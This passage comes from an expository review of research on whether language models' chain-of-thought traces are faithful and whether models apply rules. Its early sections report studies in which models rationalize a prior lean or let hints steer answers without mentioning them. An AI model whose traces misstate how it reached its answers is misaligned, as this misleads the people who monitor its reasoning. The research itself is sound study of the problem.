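Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering. That is higher than the unfaithfulness rate of any of the three reasoning models, so ambiguity could account for all of their contradictions, but not for most of GPT-4o-mini's.

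Reasoning for longer did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly higher rate when it could use up to 64,000 tokens than when it could use 1,024. With the smaller limit, it often declined to answer because it lacked information, whereas with the larger one it sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no.

The researchers think the model often leans towards yes or no first and then builds an argument to fit. Alternatively, rewording the question may change which facts the model recalls, and the model may then reason faithfully from those facts. In 52% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the facts changed but the argument stayed the same. For example, the model gave different release dates for the same film. Differences in recall could explain many of these pairs.

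Recall is a less likely explanation for the 18% of pairs in which the model used the same facts but switched arguments. Probes could also partly detect the lean before the reasoning began. This is fairly good evidence that some traces were rationalizations, although Arcuschin and colleagues caution that they have not established causation.

A model may give a contradictory pair of answers because it is unsure of the order, rather than because it knows the right order and conceals it. The researchers chose items with close values, and a solver that compares imprecise ranks will be unsure about such items. A slight preference for one answer could then decide both questions. In that case, the trace would be misleading because it presents a firm argument for a choice that had only a weak basis.

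### Causing the answer without explaining it

The biased swap trace shows that an answer can depend on a trace that is unfaithful. The model might really have worked out its answer from the line that left out the second swap. In that case, correcting the line would change the answer to "the cup", and the line would pass a step-editing test. The trace would still be unfaithful because it omits the pattern that produced the mistake. Similarly, the hints that Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave to distilled models led the trace towards an answer without appearing in it.

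Conversely, a trace that doesn't cause the answer can still be faithful under the looser of the two definitions. Lanham and colleagues accept this possibility but see no strong reason to expect such a trace to be accurate.

Experiments confirm that an answer's dependence on the trace and the trace's faithfulness do not always go together. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stayed the same with and without a trace mostly on questions where the model started with a strong belief. Unfaithful traces were more common where its initial belief was weak. A model with a weak belief can benefit more from reasoning, but a hint can probably also sway it more easily. If researchers treated every trace that left the answer unchanged as unfaithful, they would often focus on questions where unfaithful traces are less common.

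Similarity between a trace and the network's internal processing is not enough either. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Qianli Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a trace. The overlap was generally high, but it was a poor guide to how much the shared features mattered. Removing those features had an above-median effect in 54% of the cases with above-median overlap, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Some features that affected the answer corresponded to ideas absent from the trace.

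Reading a trace closely may therefore not reveal whether it is faithful. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge that saw only the text with a detector that used the network's internal values. On five sets of traces from a Qwen3 model, the judge's accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful traces, ranged from 44% to 67%, while the detector's averaged about 75%. Guessing would give 50%. The detector learned from labelled traces, so its accuracy is only as meaningful as those labels, and there is still no direct record of a model's reasoning to check them against.

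## Whether the written steps must be correct to help

A written step can affect the answer without being correct. In the experiments on altered steps, researchers inserted errors into a model's steps as it answered, and the model sometimes reasoned from the errors and sometimes recovered. Others have put errors into prompt examples or into the traces a model trains on. Some have also used programs to check whether a model's own steps are valid.

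### Wrong examples in a prompt

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the worked examples in prompts so that the reasoning no longer made sense. One example asks how many chocolates two sisters have left if they start with 32 and 42 and eat 35. The correct steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid steps are 42 − 32 = 10, which is how many more chocolates one sister has than the other, followed by 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39. The final answer is still right, although the 6 is in neither the question nor the earlier steps.

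The tests used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on GSM8K and on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts. The F1 score used for Bamboogle measures how closely an answer matches the right one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K accuracy | Bamboogle F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% | 20.6 |
| Correct reasoning | 48.5% | 45.2 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% | 39.4 |
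| Reasoning in the wrong order | 23.1% | 33.8 |
| Reasoning about something else | 11.0% | 23.9 |

Examples with invalid reasoning kept about three quarters of the gain on both sets. Putting the parts of the reasoning in the wrong order reduced the gain much more, and irrelevant reasoning removed most or all of it.

Although the examples contained bad reasoning, InstructGPT's own steps were almost always valid when its answers were right. The experiment therefore shows that a model can answer correctly without valid examples, but not that it can do so without valid steps of its own. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to reason this way during pretraining, and that the examples mainly showed it what kind of text to write. They left out swap problems because their steps all have nearly the same form, which leaves little to vary.

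### Decoding a cipher letter by letter

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied a task that relies on alphabetical order. A shift cipher moves every letter forward by a fixed number of places, so a shift of three turns CAT into FDW. Decoding the word requires counting back the same number of places. GPT-4 scored zero for most shifts when it answered directly, but its accuracy averaged 32% when it wrote down each decoded letter first.

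The researchers then told GPT-4 to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. The gain disappeared, and GPT-4 often answered with likely words related to the prompt's topic, such as "encryption". The gain had evidently come from writing the letters rather than from the number of steps.

Yet GPT-4 could give the right answer even when some of the letters in its written steps were wrong. With a shift of 13, it correctly decoded 70 of 100 common words, such as "mariner", but only 26 of 100 unlikely strings, such as "xcbrouw". In 55 of those 70 correct answers, the letters in the written steps did not spell the word. If the letters spelled STAZ, for instance, the model might still answer STAY. This tendency causes errors when the right answer is an unlikely string. With a shift of four, GPT-4 decoded every letter of 21 such strings correctly, then gave the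 wrong final answer for 14 of them.

Wrong letters often did no harm, but hiding the letters ruined performance. This is probably because a mostly correct series of letters narrows the answer down to a few words, and the model can choose among them using its knowledge of common words. A row of asterisks doesn't narrow the answer down at all.

Prabhakar and colleagues describe GPT-4's performance as noisy reasoning mixed with memorization and a preference for probable answers. The evidence for noisy reasoning is that accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered at the largest shifts. This is what we would expect if decoding a letter took

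min(n, 26 − n)

hidden operations for a shift of n, each with some chance of error. A shift of 25 is easy because moving one letter forward undoes it. The evidence for memorization is a jump in accuracy at 13, which is the hardest shift by this count but by far the most common one online.

A mix of rule following and memory explains the results better than either alone. GPT-4 did better on words than on nonsense, which would not happen if it only applied the rule. It also improved between shifts of 20 and 25, which memory of familiar ciphers would not explain. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic but did not do it reliably on letters.

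### Search traces in mazes

Programs can check traces completely when the traces follow a known algorithm. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares to explore and always explores the one with the lowest value of

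f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to square n, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from n to the goal. The trace has a "create" line for each square that A* adds to the list and a "close" line for each square it explores.

The checker replays these lines in order. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, explores a square that is not on the list, or leads to a path different from the model's final path. For a model trained on mazes without loops, 97.7% of correct solutions to similar mazes had valid traces. For a model trained and tested on mazes with loops, 81.1% of correct solutions did.

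Valmeekam and colleagues then trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the trace for another maze. They also repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, using traces written in ordinary sentences. The table shows how often models trained on mazes without loops found a correct path:

| Model and training | Similar mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
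|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Small model, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Small model, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

In the small models, irrelevant traces worked about as well as correct ones and far better than no traces. For models trained on mazes with loops, swapped traces gave 89.1% accuracy on similar mazes, compared with 56.2% for correct traces.

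Part of this advantage may arise because the small models trained on correct traces more often wrote traces that the checker could not parse. Across the test mazes, this happened with about a third of their traces, compared with 10% or fewer of those from the models trained on swapped traces. A model has many chances to go wrong when its trace has to match the maze, but a swapped trace only has to resemble some search, so an error in it can't mislead the model.

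Valmeekam and colleagues regard the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with the others because training on swapped, irrelevant traces greatly improved on the original model, which solved 1.3% of similar mazes. However, training on paths alone also improved on it greatly. Swapped traces led to worse results than paths alone on four of the five kinds of maze, and worse results than correct traces on all five. So in this model, swapped traces added little or nothing to the benefit of training on paths, while correct traces helped considerably with long corridors.

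Reinforcement learning did not reliably make traces more valid. In the small model trained on correct traces for mazes with loops, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the corresponding model for mazes without loops, accuracy also improved, and that share stayed at 97% to 98%.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

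*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems. Each sentence states one quantity, and the sentences come in random order. The solver has to define every quantity before using it, so finding a workable order is part of the task. All arithmetic is modulo 23.

In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has three more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The task is to find how many organs a marsh has. A valid trace gets 18 ilea, 21 manatees and 21 glands, then, working modulo 23, 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee and 21 × 16 = 14 organs per marsh. The trace omits the problem's irrelevant sentence about walruses.

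In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on iGSM problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. Their checker checks that each step uses the right quantities, that those quantities appeared earlier, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question.

A model trained only on valid traces wrote invalid ones for 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% with 20 and 31.6% with 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations were in the proper format and had correct arithmetic, so their errors could be found only by comparing them with the problem.

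However, many of these faults did not affect the final answer. In the manatee problem, adding the number of manatees instead of the number of glands is a mistake, but both numbers are 21. At 23 operations, 377 traces with correct answers were invalid because a step had the wrong inputs. In 234 of them, the step still produced the right value, and in 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. The model may well have worked out these answers from its written steps, including the mistaken one. The 31.6% figure is therefore weak evidence that the model reached its answers without using the trace.

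How often a correct answer comes with an invalid trace also depends on how well the model has learned the task. Puduppully and colleagues' model gave both a correct answer and a valid trace on 39.7% of problems with 23 operations. Ye and colleagues had reported 76.8% by the same standard, so at most 23.2% of their model's correct answers had invalid traces. Puduppully and colleagues used the same recipe but could not match the earlier results, and doubling the training raised their figure only to 41.3%.

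### Scrambled traces and borrowed traces

Puduppully and colleagues also corrupted the traces in the training data in two ways. For some models, they took the first part of each trace and put its tokens in random order, leaving the rest intact. For others, they swapped traces between problems, as in the maze experiments. The models learned to write traces of the same kind, and none of those traces passed the checker. The table shows how often their answers were right:

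| Operations | Valid traces | First 10% of sentences scrambled | First 30% scrambled | Swapped traces | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| 12 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 89.8% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 74.9% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 83.9% | 43.5% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 60.1% | 27.8% | 17.4% | 17.7% |

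On the longest problems, the models trained on swapped traces or on no traces did little or no better than always answering zero, which would score about 15%. Small differences at 23 operations mean little, since two models trained the same way on valid traces differed by about ten points.

Scrambling the first 10% of sentences made no clear difference to accuracy. It probably affected only the first sentence or two of each training trace, although it scrambled 21% of the tokens on average. A trace scrambled this way can fail a strict checker and still contain most of a correct solution. The opening sentences tend to define quantities whose values the problem gives directly, and a model that wrote no trace could solve every test problem that needed four or fewer operations. So the model could probably recover the missing steps in a single pass and work normally from there.

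Heavier scrambling destroyed more of this information. A model trained on completely scrambled traces did worse than the model without traces, solving 66.6% of problems with up to 15 operations compared with 87.6%.

The model with swapped traces reached 81.7% accuracy over the same range, but the model without traces did better, so the swapped traces didn't help. Nearly half of these problems had at most four operations, and the model with swapped traces apparently learned to solve short problems directly and write a trace it didn't use.

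### Why irrelevant traces sometimes help

Training on randomly swapped traces doesn't teach a model to make its trace depend on the problem. In two examples from Puduppully and colleagues, a model answered different problems correctly after writing about canned peas and canned broth, which neither problem mentions. The two traces were identical except for the letters standing for the quantities. Such a trace can't store intermediate results, so at most it gives the network more positions at which to compute, as a row of dots does.

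Research on filler suggests this might be enough when the steps can run in parallel. In experiments by Jacob Pfau and colleagues, which Puduppully and colleagues summarize, models trained to write filler did well on 3SUM, a task of looking for three numbers with a particular sum. A network can check many combinations at the same time, and filler worked almost as well on this task as a chain of thought whose steps could also run in parallel. But as the depth limit would lead us to expect, filler did not seem to match an ordinary chain of thought, in which each step needs the result of the one before.

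iGSM problems with more operations generally need more work in sequence, so irrelevant traces fail as the problems deepen. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar mazes, by contrast, changed the layout within a grid of fixed size. The form of the answer may matter too. An iGSM answer is one number, whereas the path through a maze is itself a series of written steps, and each square in it shows the model how far it has got. An irrelevant trace followed by a path still leaves the model some useful text to work from.

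None of this fully explains why the small maze models did so much better with swapped traces than with paths alone. Qwen3-8B did not need such traces, so the benefit may depend on how easily a network learns the task.

The asterisk test seems to be an exception, because GPT-4 gained nothing from the row of symbols. Prabhakar and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models could use such symbols only after special training. That no longer holds for every model, because filler helped DeepSeek V3 in tests by Brauer and colleagues. So whether meaningless filler helps seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

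These results suggest that a model might solve short swap problems after writing an irrelevant trace, or none at all. With many swaps among five or more people, it should increasingly need a record of who has which object. Small errors in the record would not change the answer if they involved someone whose object did not affect it.

### Whether models trained on iGSM learn to reason

Ye and colleagues see their iGSM results as evidence that small language models can learn to reason. No test problem shared a solution template (the structure left after removing names and numbers) with a training problem. Even problems with exactly 15 operations have at least 7 billion templates, so the model could not have memorized them all. It also solved problems longer than any in its training and almost always left out unnecessary calculations. Using probes, the researchers could identify from the model's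 internal values which quantities it would need before it wrote anything. They conclude that it planned its solution in advance.

The later experiments support part of this case. The model that Puduppully and colleagues trained on valid traces got 83.3% of the 20-operation problems right, and 77.0% right with a fully valid trace, although it had never seen a problem with more than 15 operations. It had learned something about continuing a calculation that carried over to longer problems. Templates and lucky guesses can't explain these results.

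But it did not reliably apply what it learned to longer problems. At 15 operations, 98.3% of problems had both a right answer and a valid trace. At 23 operations, the figure was 39.7%, whereas a constant error rate per operation would have given about 97%. The better model of Ye and colleagues reached 76.8%, whereas a constant rate would have given about 99%. These models were therefore less reliable at each step on longer problems.

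The absence of unnecessary steps is weaker evidence of planning than it appears, because every trace in ordinary training left them out. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, the models did the same. Only 40% of their traces for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after ordinary training. The models trained on these longer traces also got 67% to 69% of the 23-operation problems right, compared with 47% and 58% in two runs of ordinary training. The longer traces may have given them practice at continuing for many steps.

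The ordinary training problems also always asked for the last quantity in the chain, the one no other quantity depended on. A model could therefore avoid most unnecessary steps by calculating towards the end of the chain without considering the question. To test this, Puduppully and colleagues kept the problem the same but asked about another quantity. In the manatee problem, for example, they might ask only for the number of salivary glands. Among correct answers to problems generated with 20 operations, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. It rose from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant sentences. Most of the extra steps were part of the chain leading to the answer to the original question.

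They conclude that the lack of unnecessary steps comes from how the questions are posed, which seems too strong. More than 90% of the correct answers to the new questions still had no unnecessary steps, whereas a model that always calculated towards the end of the chain should have added some to most of them. The model seems to have usually selected the steps that the question required, and occasionally steps that suited the familiar kind of question. The evidence from probes still stands, although the model might not have planned with the information that the probes found.

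### The case against reading traces as thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that researchers should stop treating traces as a view of a model's thinking. They rely heavily on the maze experiments, which several of them conducted, and Subbarao Kambhampati also co-wrote the iGSM study by Puduppully and colleagues. These studies are therefore not independent, although their results don't all support the same conclusion.

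Kambhampati and colleagues argue that there is little reason to expect valid steps, because reinforcement learning typically rewards the final answer and ignores the content of the trace. They suggest that the trace's resemblance to human reasoning may come only from imitation. DeepSeek-R1's makers drew attention to moments when the model wrote "aha", as if it had had an insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person may say "aha" because of a sudden change in their mind, but the model's next pass differs from the previous one only in having one more token in its input.

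They also object to treating the length of a trace as a measure of effort. A model trained on complicated mazes solved 5 of 100 trivial grids with the start and goal in open space. It often kept writing until it reached its length limit, though A* would have needed very few steps.

As an alternative, they propose that a trace is an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to make because it raises the chance of success:

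P(solve T | T + A) > P(solve T | T)

where T is the task and A is the added text. The addition does not have to mean anything to a human reader. They limit their conclusion accordingly, and say that traces can have an interpretable meaning but need not.

The maze results support this limited conclusion well. The small models benefited from traces that were unrelated to the maze they were solving, so a trace can help a model even if it doesn't make sense.

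The evidence gives much less support to the broader suggestion that the meaning of traces has little to do with why they help. GPT-4 lost its whole gain when asterisks replaced the letters, and swapped iGSM traces were useless on long problems. Puduppully and colleagues themselves say that the meaning of traces seems to matter for generalization. The proposal about prompts is consistent with this, because a correct intermediate result is also an addition that raises the chance of success. The point about "aha" is a good reason not to read a hidden insight into one word, but a line that correctly gives the arrangement after a swap can be exactly what the model needs, even though it too reaches the next pass only as extra tokens.

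Kambhampati and colleagues say there is only circumstantial evidence that written steps correspond to internal computations. The evidence is now somewhat better for simple tasks. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed how Qwen3-4B internally represented one step in a chain of lookups, the model usually gave the answer that the new step implied. This does not establish that the long, rambling traces of the leading models work the same way.

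They advise verifying answers rather than trusting them because the traces look convincing. In a study they describe, people who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one when they also saw the trace or a summary of it. A proper check of the trace can still help indicate whether the answer is right. On the 23-operation iGSM problems, the model's answer was right 94% of the time when the trace passed the checker and 32% when it did not. But the checker had an exact description of each problem, and a reader who looked only for undefined symbols and bad arithmetic would have missed many of the faults.

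## What evidence would show that a model applies a rule

A trace can pass a strict checker even if the model produced each line by some method other than the rule it seems to apply. So to show that a model applies a rule, researchers have to exclude other procedures that would give the same answers. Psychologists have long faced this problem when studying people, and their criteria suggest tests for language models.

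### Why correct answers fit many rules

Suppose a problem states that Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cy, then asks who is taller, Ann or Cy. A model could apply transitivity, but it could also choose the first name in the question or the first name in the premises. If a test always puts the taller person first, all three procedures score 100%. Changes in wording separate them:

| Version | Apply transitivity | Choose the first name in the question | Choose the first name in the premises |
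|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann | Ann | Ann |
| The question asks "Cy or Ann?" | Ann | Cy | Ann |
| The premises say that Cy is shorter than Bea and Bea is shorter than Ann | Ann | Ann | Cy |

A model that gets all three versions right could still be relying on the fact that Ann is never the shorter person in a premise. More questions would exclude this shortcut too, but some other rule will always fit any finite set of answers. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Their answers fit both addition and an invented operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke argues that nothing in the person's past thoughts determines which operation they meant.

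The psychologists Hahn and Chater (1998) set Kripke's problem aside in *Similarity and rules* because it is so general that it would threaten all of cognitive science. The same response seems reasonable for language models. A useful test only has to exclude the rival procedures that a model could plausibly have learned, not every conceivable rule.

A rule can fit all of a model's answers without having produced them. In a 1970 paper on linguistics, the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behavior that fits a rule from behavior that the rule guides. A rule fits behavior if it describes the behavior correctly, but guides it only if the person knows the rule and can state it. Hahn and Chater similarly distinguish planets, which move as Newton's laws describe without using those laws, from a motorist, who stops at a red light partly because of what they know about traffic rules. They argue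 that a system follows a rule only if it contains a representation of the rule that affects what the system does.

Hahn and Chater's standard is stricter than Boghossian's weaker notion, which covers a pocket calculator. For them, a program that always infers Q from "P" and "if P then Q" because of how its machinery works is not following that rule of inference if it contains no representation of the rule. They say the same of ordinary neural networks, which do not compare the input with a stored rule as activity flows through the weights. A network whose weights carried out transitive inference perfectly would therefore meet Boghossian's weaker standard but not theirs. A language model is a less clear case than the networks of 1998, because a prompt can include the rule and the model has access to the prompt while it answers.

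### Eight criteria from research on people

Smith, Langston and Nisbett (1992), in *The case for rules in reasoning*, proposed eight criteria for deciding whether people use abstract rules. Each has a natural counterpart in ordering tasks:

| Criterion for people | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| They do as well with unfamiliar material as with familiar material | Accuracy is the same with invented names |
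| They do as well with abstract material as with concrete material | Accuracy is the same for "X is above Y" as for people's heights |
| Early in learning, they apply the rule to exceptions | The model treats "beat at tennis" as transitive |
| Problems that need more rules are harder | Longer chains are harder |
| Using a rule makes it easier to use again | A solved problem about weight helps with one about height |
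| They mention the rule, or part of it, when thinking aloud | The trace states the rule |
| Training on an abstract version helps with specific problems | Training on X and Y helps with heights |
| Training in another domain helps as much as training in the same one | Training on weights helps with heights as much as training on heights does |

By these criteria, Smith and colleagues found substantial evidence that people use several abstract rules on everyday problems. One is the law of large numbers, which implies that large samples are more reliable than small ones. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett had taught people the law's formal properties in brief sessions. Afterwards, those people used statistical reasoning more often and better on a wide variety of everyday problems. This is good evidence for an abstract rule because the lesson shared little with the problems except the law itself.

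Some of the criteria count mistakes as evidence that a model applies a rule. If Ann beat Bea at tennis and Bea beat Cy, it doesn't follow that Ann beat Cy. A model that concludes she did is wrong, but the error suggests that it has a general procedure for joining relations and applied it too widely. The same error would lower the model's accuracy score.

### Objections to the criteria

The main alternative to rules in this research is similarity to remembered cases. Hahn and Chater distinguish the two by how a new item matches what the person has stored. A rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" leaves out most details, and an animal either meets its conditions or doesn't. A remembered dog is as detailed as the new animal and can match it more or less closely.

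Stored cases can be abstract, which weakens several of the criteria. People produce or understand a sentence more easily after one with a related structure, even if the words differ. They may have just used a grammatical rule, or they may have stored the earlier sentence as a structure. Similarly, a solved problem about weight could help a model solve one about height because the two have the same layout. To exclude this explanation, the two problems should have the same rule but different formats.

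Hahn and Chater also object that the effect of adding more rules depends on how the mind carries them out. For networks that compose permutations in pairs, for instance, a long sequence isn't necessarily much harder than a short one. People also sometimes report rules that other evidence shows they did not follow. Hahn and Chater conclude that such reports are useful only when they agree with other measures. The experiments on unfaithful traces support the same caution for language models.

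A system can overapply a pattern without using a rule. When children say "goed" for "went", they seem to be applying a past-tense rule to an irregular verb. But computer models that only store examples make errors of this kind, and so do some neural networks.

Success beyond the range of training has a similar weakness. Suppose people learn to hold a button down longer for larger shapes, then see a shape larger than any before. If they hold the button longer than ever, they can't be copying their response to the most similar earlier shape. Hahn and Chater regard this as strong evidence that people aren't relying on similarity. But a single-layer network could learn to do the same, so it is not strong evidence for a rule. The transformer that judged distant pairs by detecting a repeated symbol is an example from ordering tasks.

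Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, criticized a different proposal, by the psychologist Steven Sloman. Sloman argued that people have one reasoning system based on associations and another based on rules, and that feeling drawn to two contradictory answers is evidence of both. In his best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely than the first, but 80% to 90% of people choose it, and many still find it appealing after someone explains this rule.

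Gigerenzer and Regier reply that the conflict may come from the wording. In some studies, 30% to 40% of people seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not active in the movement. On that reading, their answer can be reasonable. Two formal rules can also conflict, as can two sets of assumptions about the same puzzle.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret when the premises contradict world knowledge. If a model is told that goldfish are larger than dolphins and later answers that dolphins are larger, it may have failed to apply transitivity, or it may have taken the question to be about real animals. Russin and colleagues explicitly instructed models to use only the given comparisons, which makes the second explanation less likely.

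Gigerenzer and Regier also show that graded answers aren't evidence against rule following. Some programs weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence at once, which looks like association, but they explicitly follow the rules of probability rather than merely conform to them. So we can infer little about whether a language model applies a rule from the fact that it gives each answer a probability.

### People who know the rule

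A model should not have to pass every test perfectly, because people who know a rule often don't. *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* describes experiments in which people have a perfect rule for sorting new items, some of which closely resemble an earlier item from the wrong category. In one version, an imaginary creature is a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. Hahn and Chater report that in such experiments, both the rule and similarity to earlier items sometimes affect how people sort the new ones.

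With practice, people can come to rely more on remembered cases. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill*, describe a shift from working out an answer to retrieving it. They also found that people who practice a two-way rule get better at using it in the direction they have practiced. Kovacs and Ashby (2022) gave 29 people 8,400 trials each on new categories of images, enough to make their responses automatic. The results suggest that what became automatic was the response to images like those in training, not the abstract rule.

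A model that does somewhat better on familiar names, or in the direction it has seen more often, resembles people who have learned a rule and also remember specific cases. Only a large gap in performance would suggest that the model has no general rule.

### Tests for ordering tasks

The criteria and objections point to six tests that researchers can apply to ordering tasks. Earlier experiments have already produced a result for each:

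| Test | What it can rule out | A result that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Memory of particular items | Liu and colleagues found lower accuracy with meaningless strings than with true premises |
| Reversed premises | Taking the order from the text | Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's success fell from 96.5% to 84.0% |
| Greater length | A method that works only at familiar lengths | The network of Zhang and colleagues, trained on up to 20 inputs, fell from 98% at length 21 to 9% at length 25 |
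| Conflict with world knowledge | Answering from stored facts | Russin and colleagues found that written reasoning added at least 10 points in 89 of 110 combinations |
| Altered steps | A trace with no influence on the answer | Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane got the answer that the altered step implied in 76.9% of cases |
| Disabled components | One mechanism for both recall and reasoning | Russin and colleagues reduced accuracy after reasoning by disabling 32 attention heads, with little change in direct answers |

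The results in the table come from different models and tasks, so we can't add them up into a verdict on any one model.

Hahn and Chater discuss reading disorders in which some patients lose the ability to read irregular words, while others lose the ability to sound out new ones. Many researchers took this as evidence that the brain has a store of exceptions and a separate set of rules, but work with neural networks showed that there could be two separate routes without rules in either. Likewise, disabling attention heads in the experiment might show that the model has separate components without showing that any of them applies a rule.

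Running each test separately has another weakness, because a model could pass each one with a different shortcut. A better problem defeats several shortcuts at the same time. Suppose the premises are:

> The horse is heavier than the elephant. The mouse is heavier than the rabbit. The sheep is heavier than the horse. The rabbit is heavier than the sheep.

The premises imply that the rabbit is heavier than the horse, so the correct answer to "Is the horse heavier than the rabbit?" is "no". A model would get this wrong if it used world knowledge or chose the first animal in the question or in the text. Counting how often each animal appears as the heavier one doesn't help, because each appears once as the heavier and once as the lighter. No premise compares the two, so the model can't copy the answer. A model that always answers "no" would still be right, so we should also ask whether the rabbit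 is heavier than the horse and require both answers to be correct.

A model could solve even this problem by ranking the animals as it reads the premises and then comparing their ranks. To distinguish this from chaining, researchers still need to test how performance varies with the distance between animals in the order, or alter the network's internal ranks and see how its answers change.

### Changing a rule stated in the prompt

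None of these tests changes the rule itself. If the prompt states the rule, we can change that statement, keep the case the same, and check whether the answer changes as the new rule requires. This comes close to what Hahn and Chater ask for, since the statement is a representation of the rule and the test shows whether it affects behavior. The harder sorting task of Kazemi and colleagues works this way. For example, "pony, queen, rope" is in order under the usual alphabet, but if r and p trade places, the correct order becomes "rope, queen, pony".

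Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, used rules that no model could know from general knowledge. The task involved no ordering. Each case paired a note about a patient with a minor complaint with an instruction to classify the case as "immediate" if the note contained a code word such as "saffron". Most of the models were decision models, which give a probability for each allowed answer after a single forward pass and write no text. Delaunay asked for the answer in two formats, as a choice from a list and as a true-or-false judgment. The table shows how often four of the models followed three kinds of rule, with the list format first:

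| Model | One code word | Either of two words | Both of two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 0% / 30% | 62% / 100% | 14% / 34% |
| Tev1-4B | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 48% / 100% |
| Clef-27B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, answering with one token | 98% / 98% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 96% |

Without the stated rule, the notes would almost certainly not have been classified as "immediate", so the high scores are good evidence that the rule affected the answer. They also show that models can follow a simple new rule without writing out any steps, so chain of thought isn't necessary for rule following in this task.

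Tev1-4B almost always followed the rule that required both words on true-or-false questions, but only about half the time when it chose from a list. It could evidently combine the two conditions in one pass, so the failures probably come from how the list format interacted with the rule. Tev1-0.8B did much better with the rule that accepted either of two words than with the simpler rule about one word. The notes for the two-word rule contained both words, so this small model may have been responding to the amount of suggestive text in the notes rather than checking a condition.

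The models also did poorly on longer words that contain a code word, such as "velvetwood" for "velvet", giving the expected answer only 28% to 31% of the time. Part of the problem may be that the rule is ambiguous, since it is debatable whether a rule about the word "velvet" should apply to "velvetwood".

When a note contains both code words, the answer "immediate" fits a rule that requires both and a rule that requires only one. Delaunay separated these by removing words and computing

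I = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

where v is the model's probability for "immediate" with the given code words present. If the model requires both words, the values are ideally 1, 0, 0 and 0, so I is 1. If either word is enough, they are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so I is −1. Among cases where the models had given the required answer, the sign matched the stated rule 98% to 100% of the time. This is much better evidence than the original answers, because it shows that the models' answers changed in the way that the particular rule required.

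### Thresholds inferred from choices

A decision rule can also set a threshold, for example "screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 10%". Applying it requires comparing two numbers, which is a very small ordering task. But only one of the numbers is in the prompt, so we can't tell from a single choice whether the model applied the rule. If the model chooses not to screen a patient, it may not have used the threshold, or it may have applied the rule to an estimated probability of 5%.

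*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) dealt with this by collecting many responses about the same case. It used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, nine models gave 16 responses, including probability estimates and yes-or-no decisions, and wrote out their reasoning before each.

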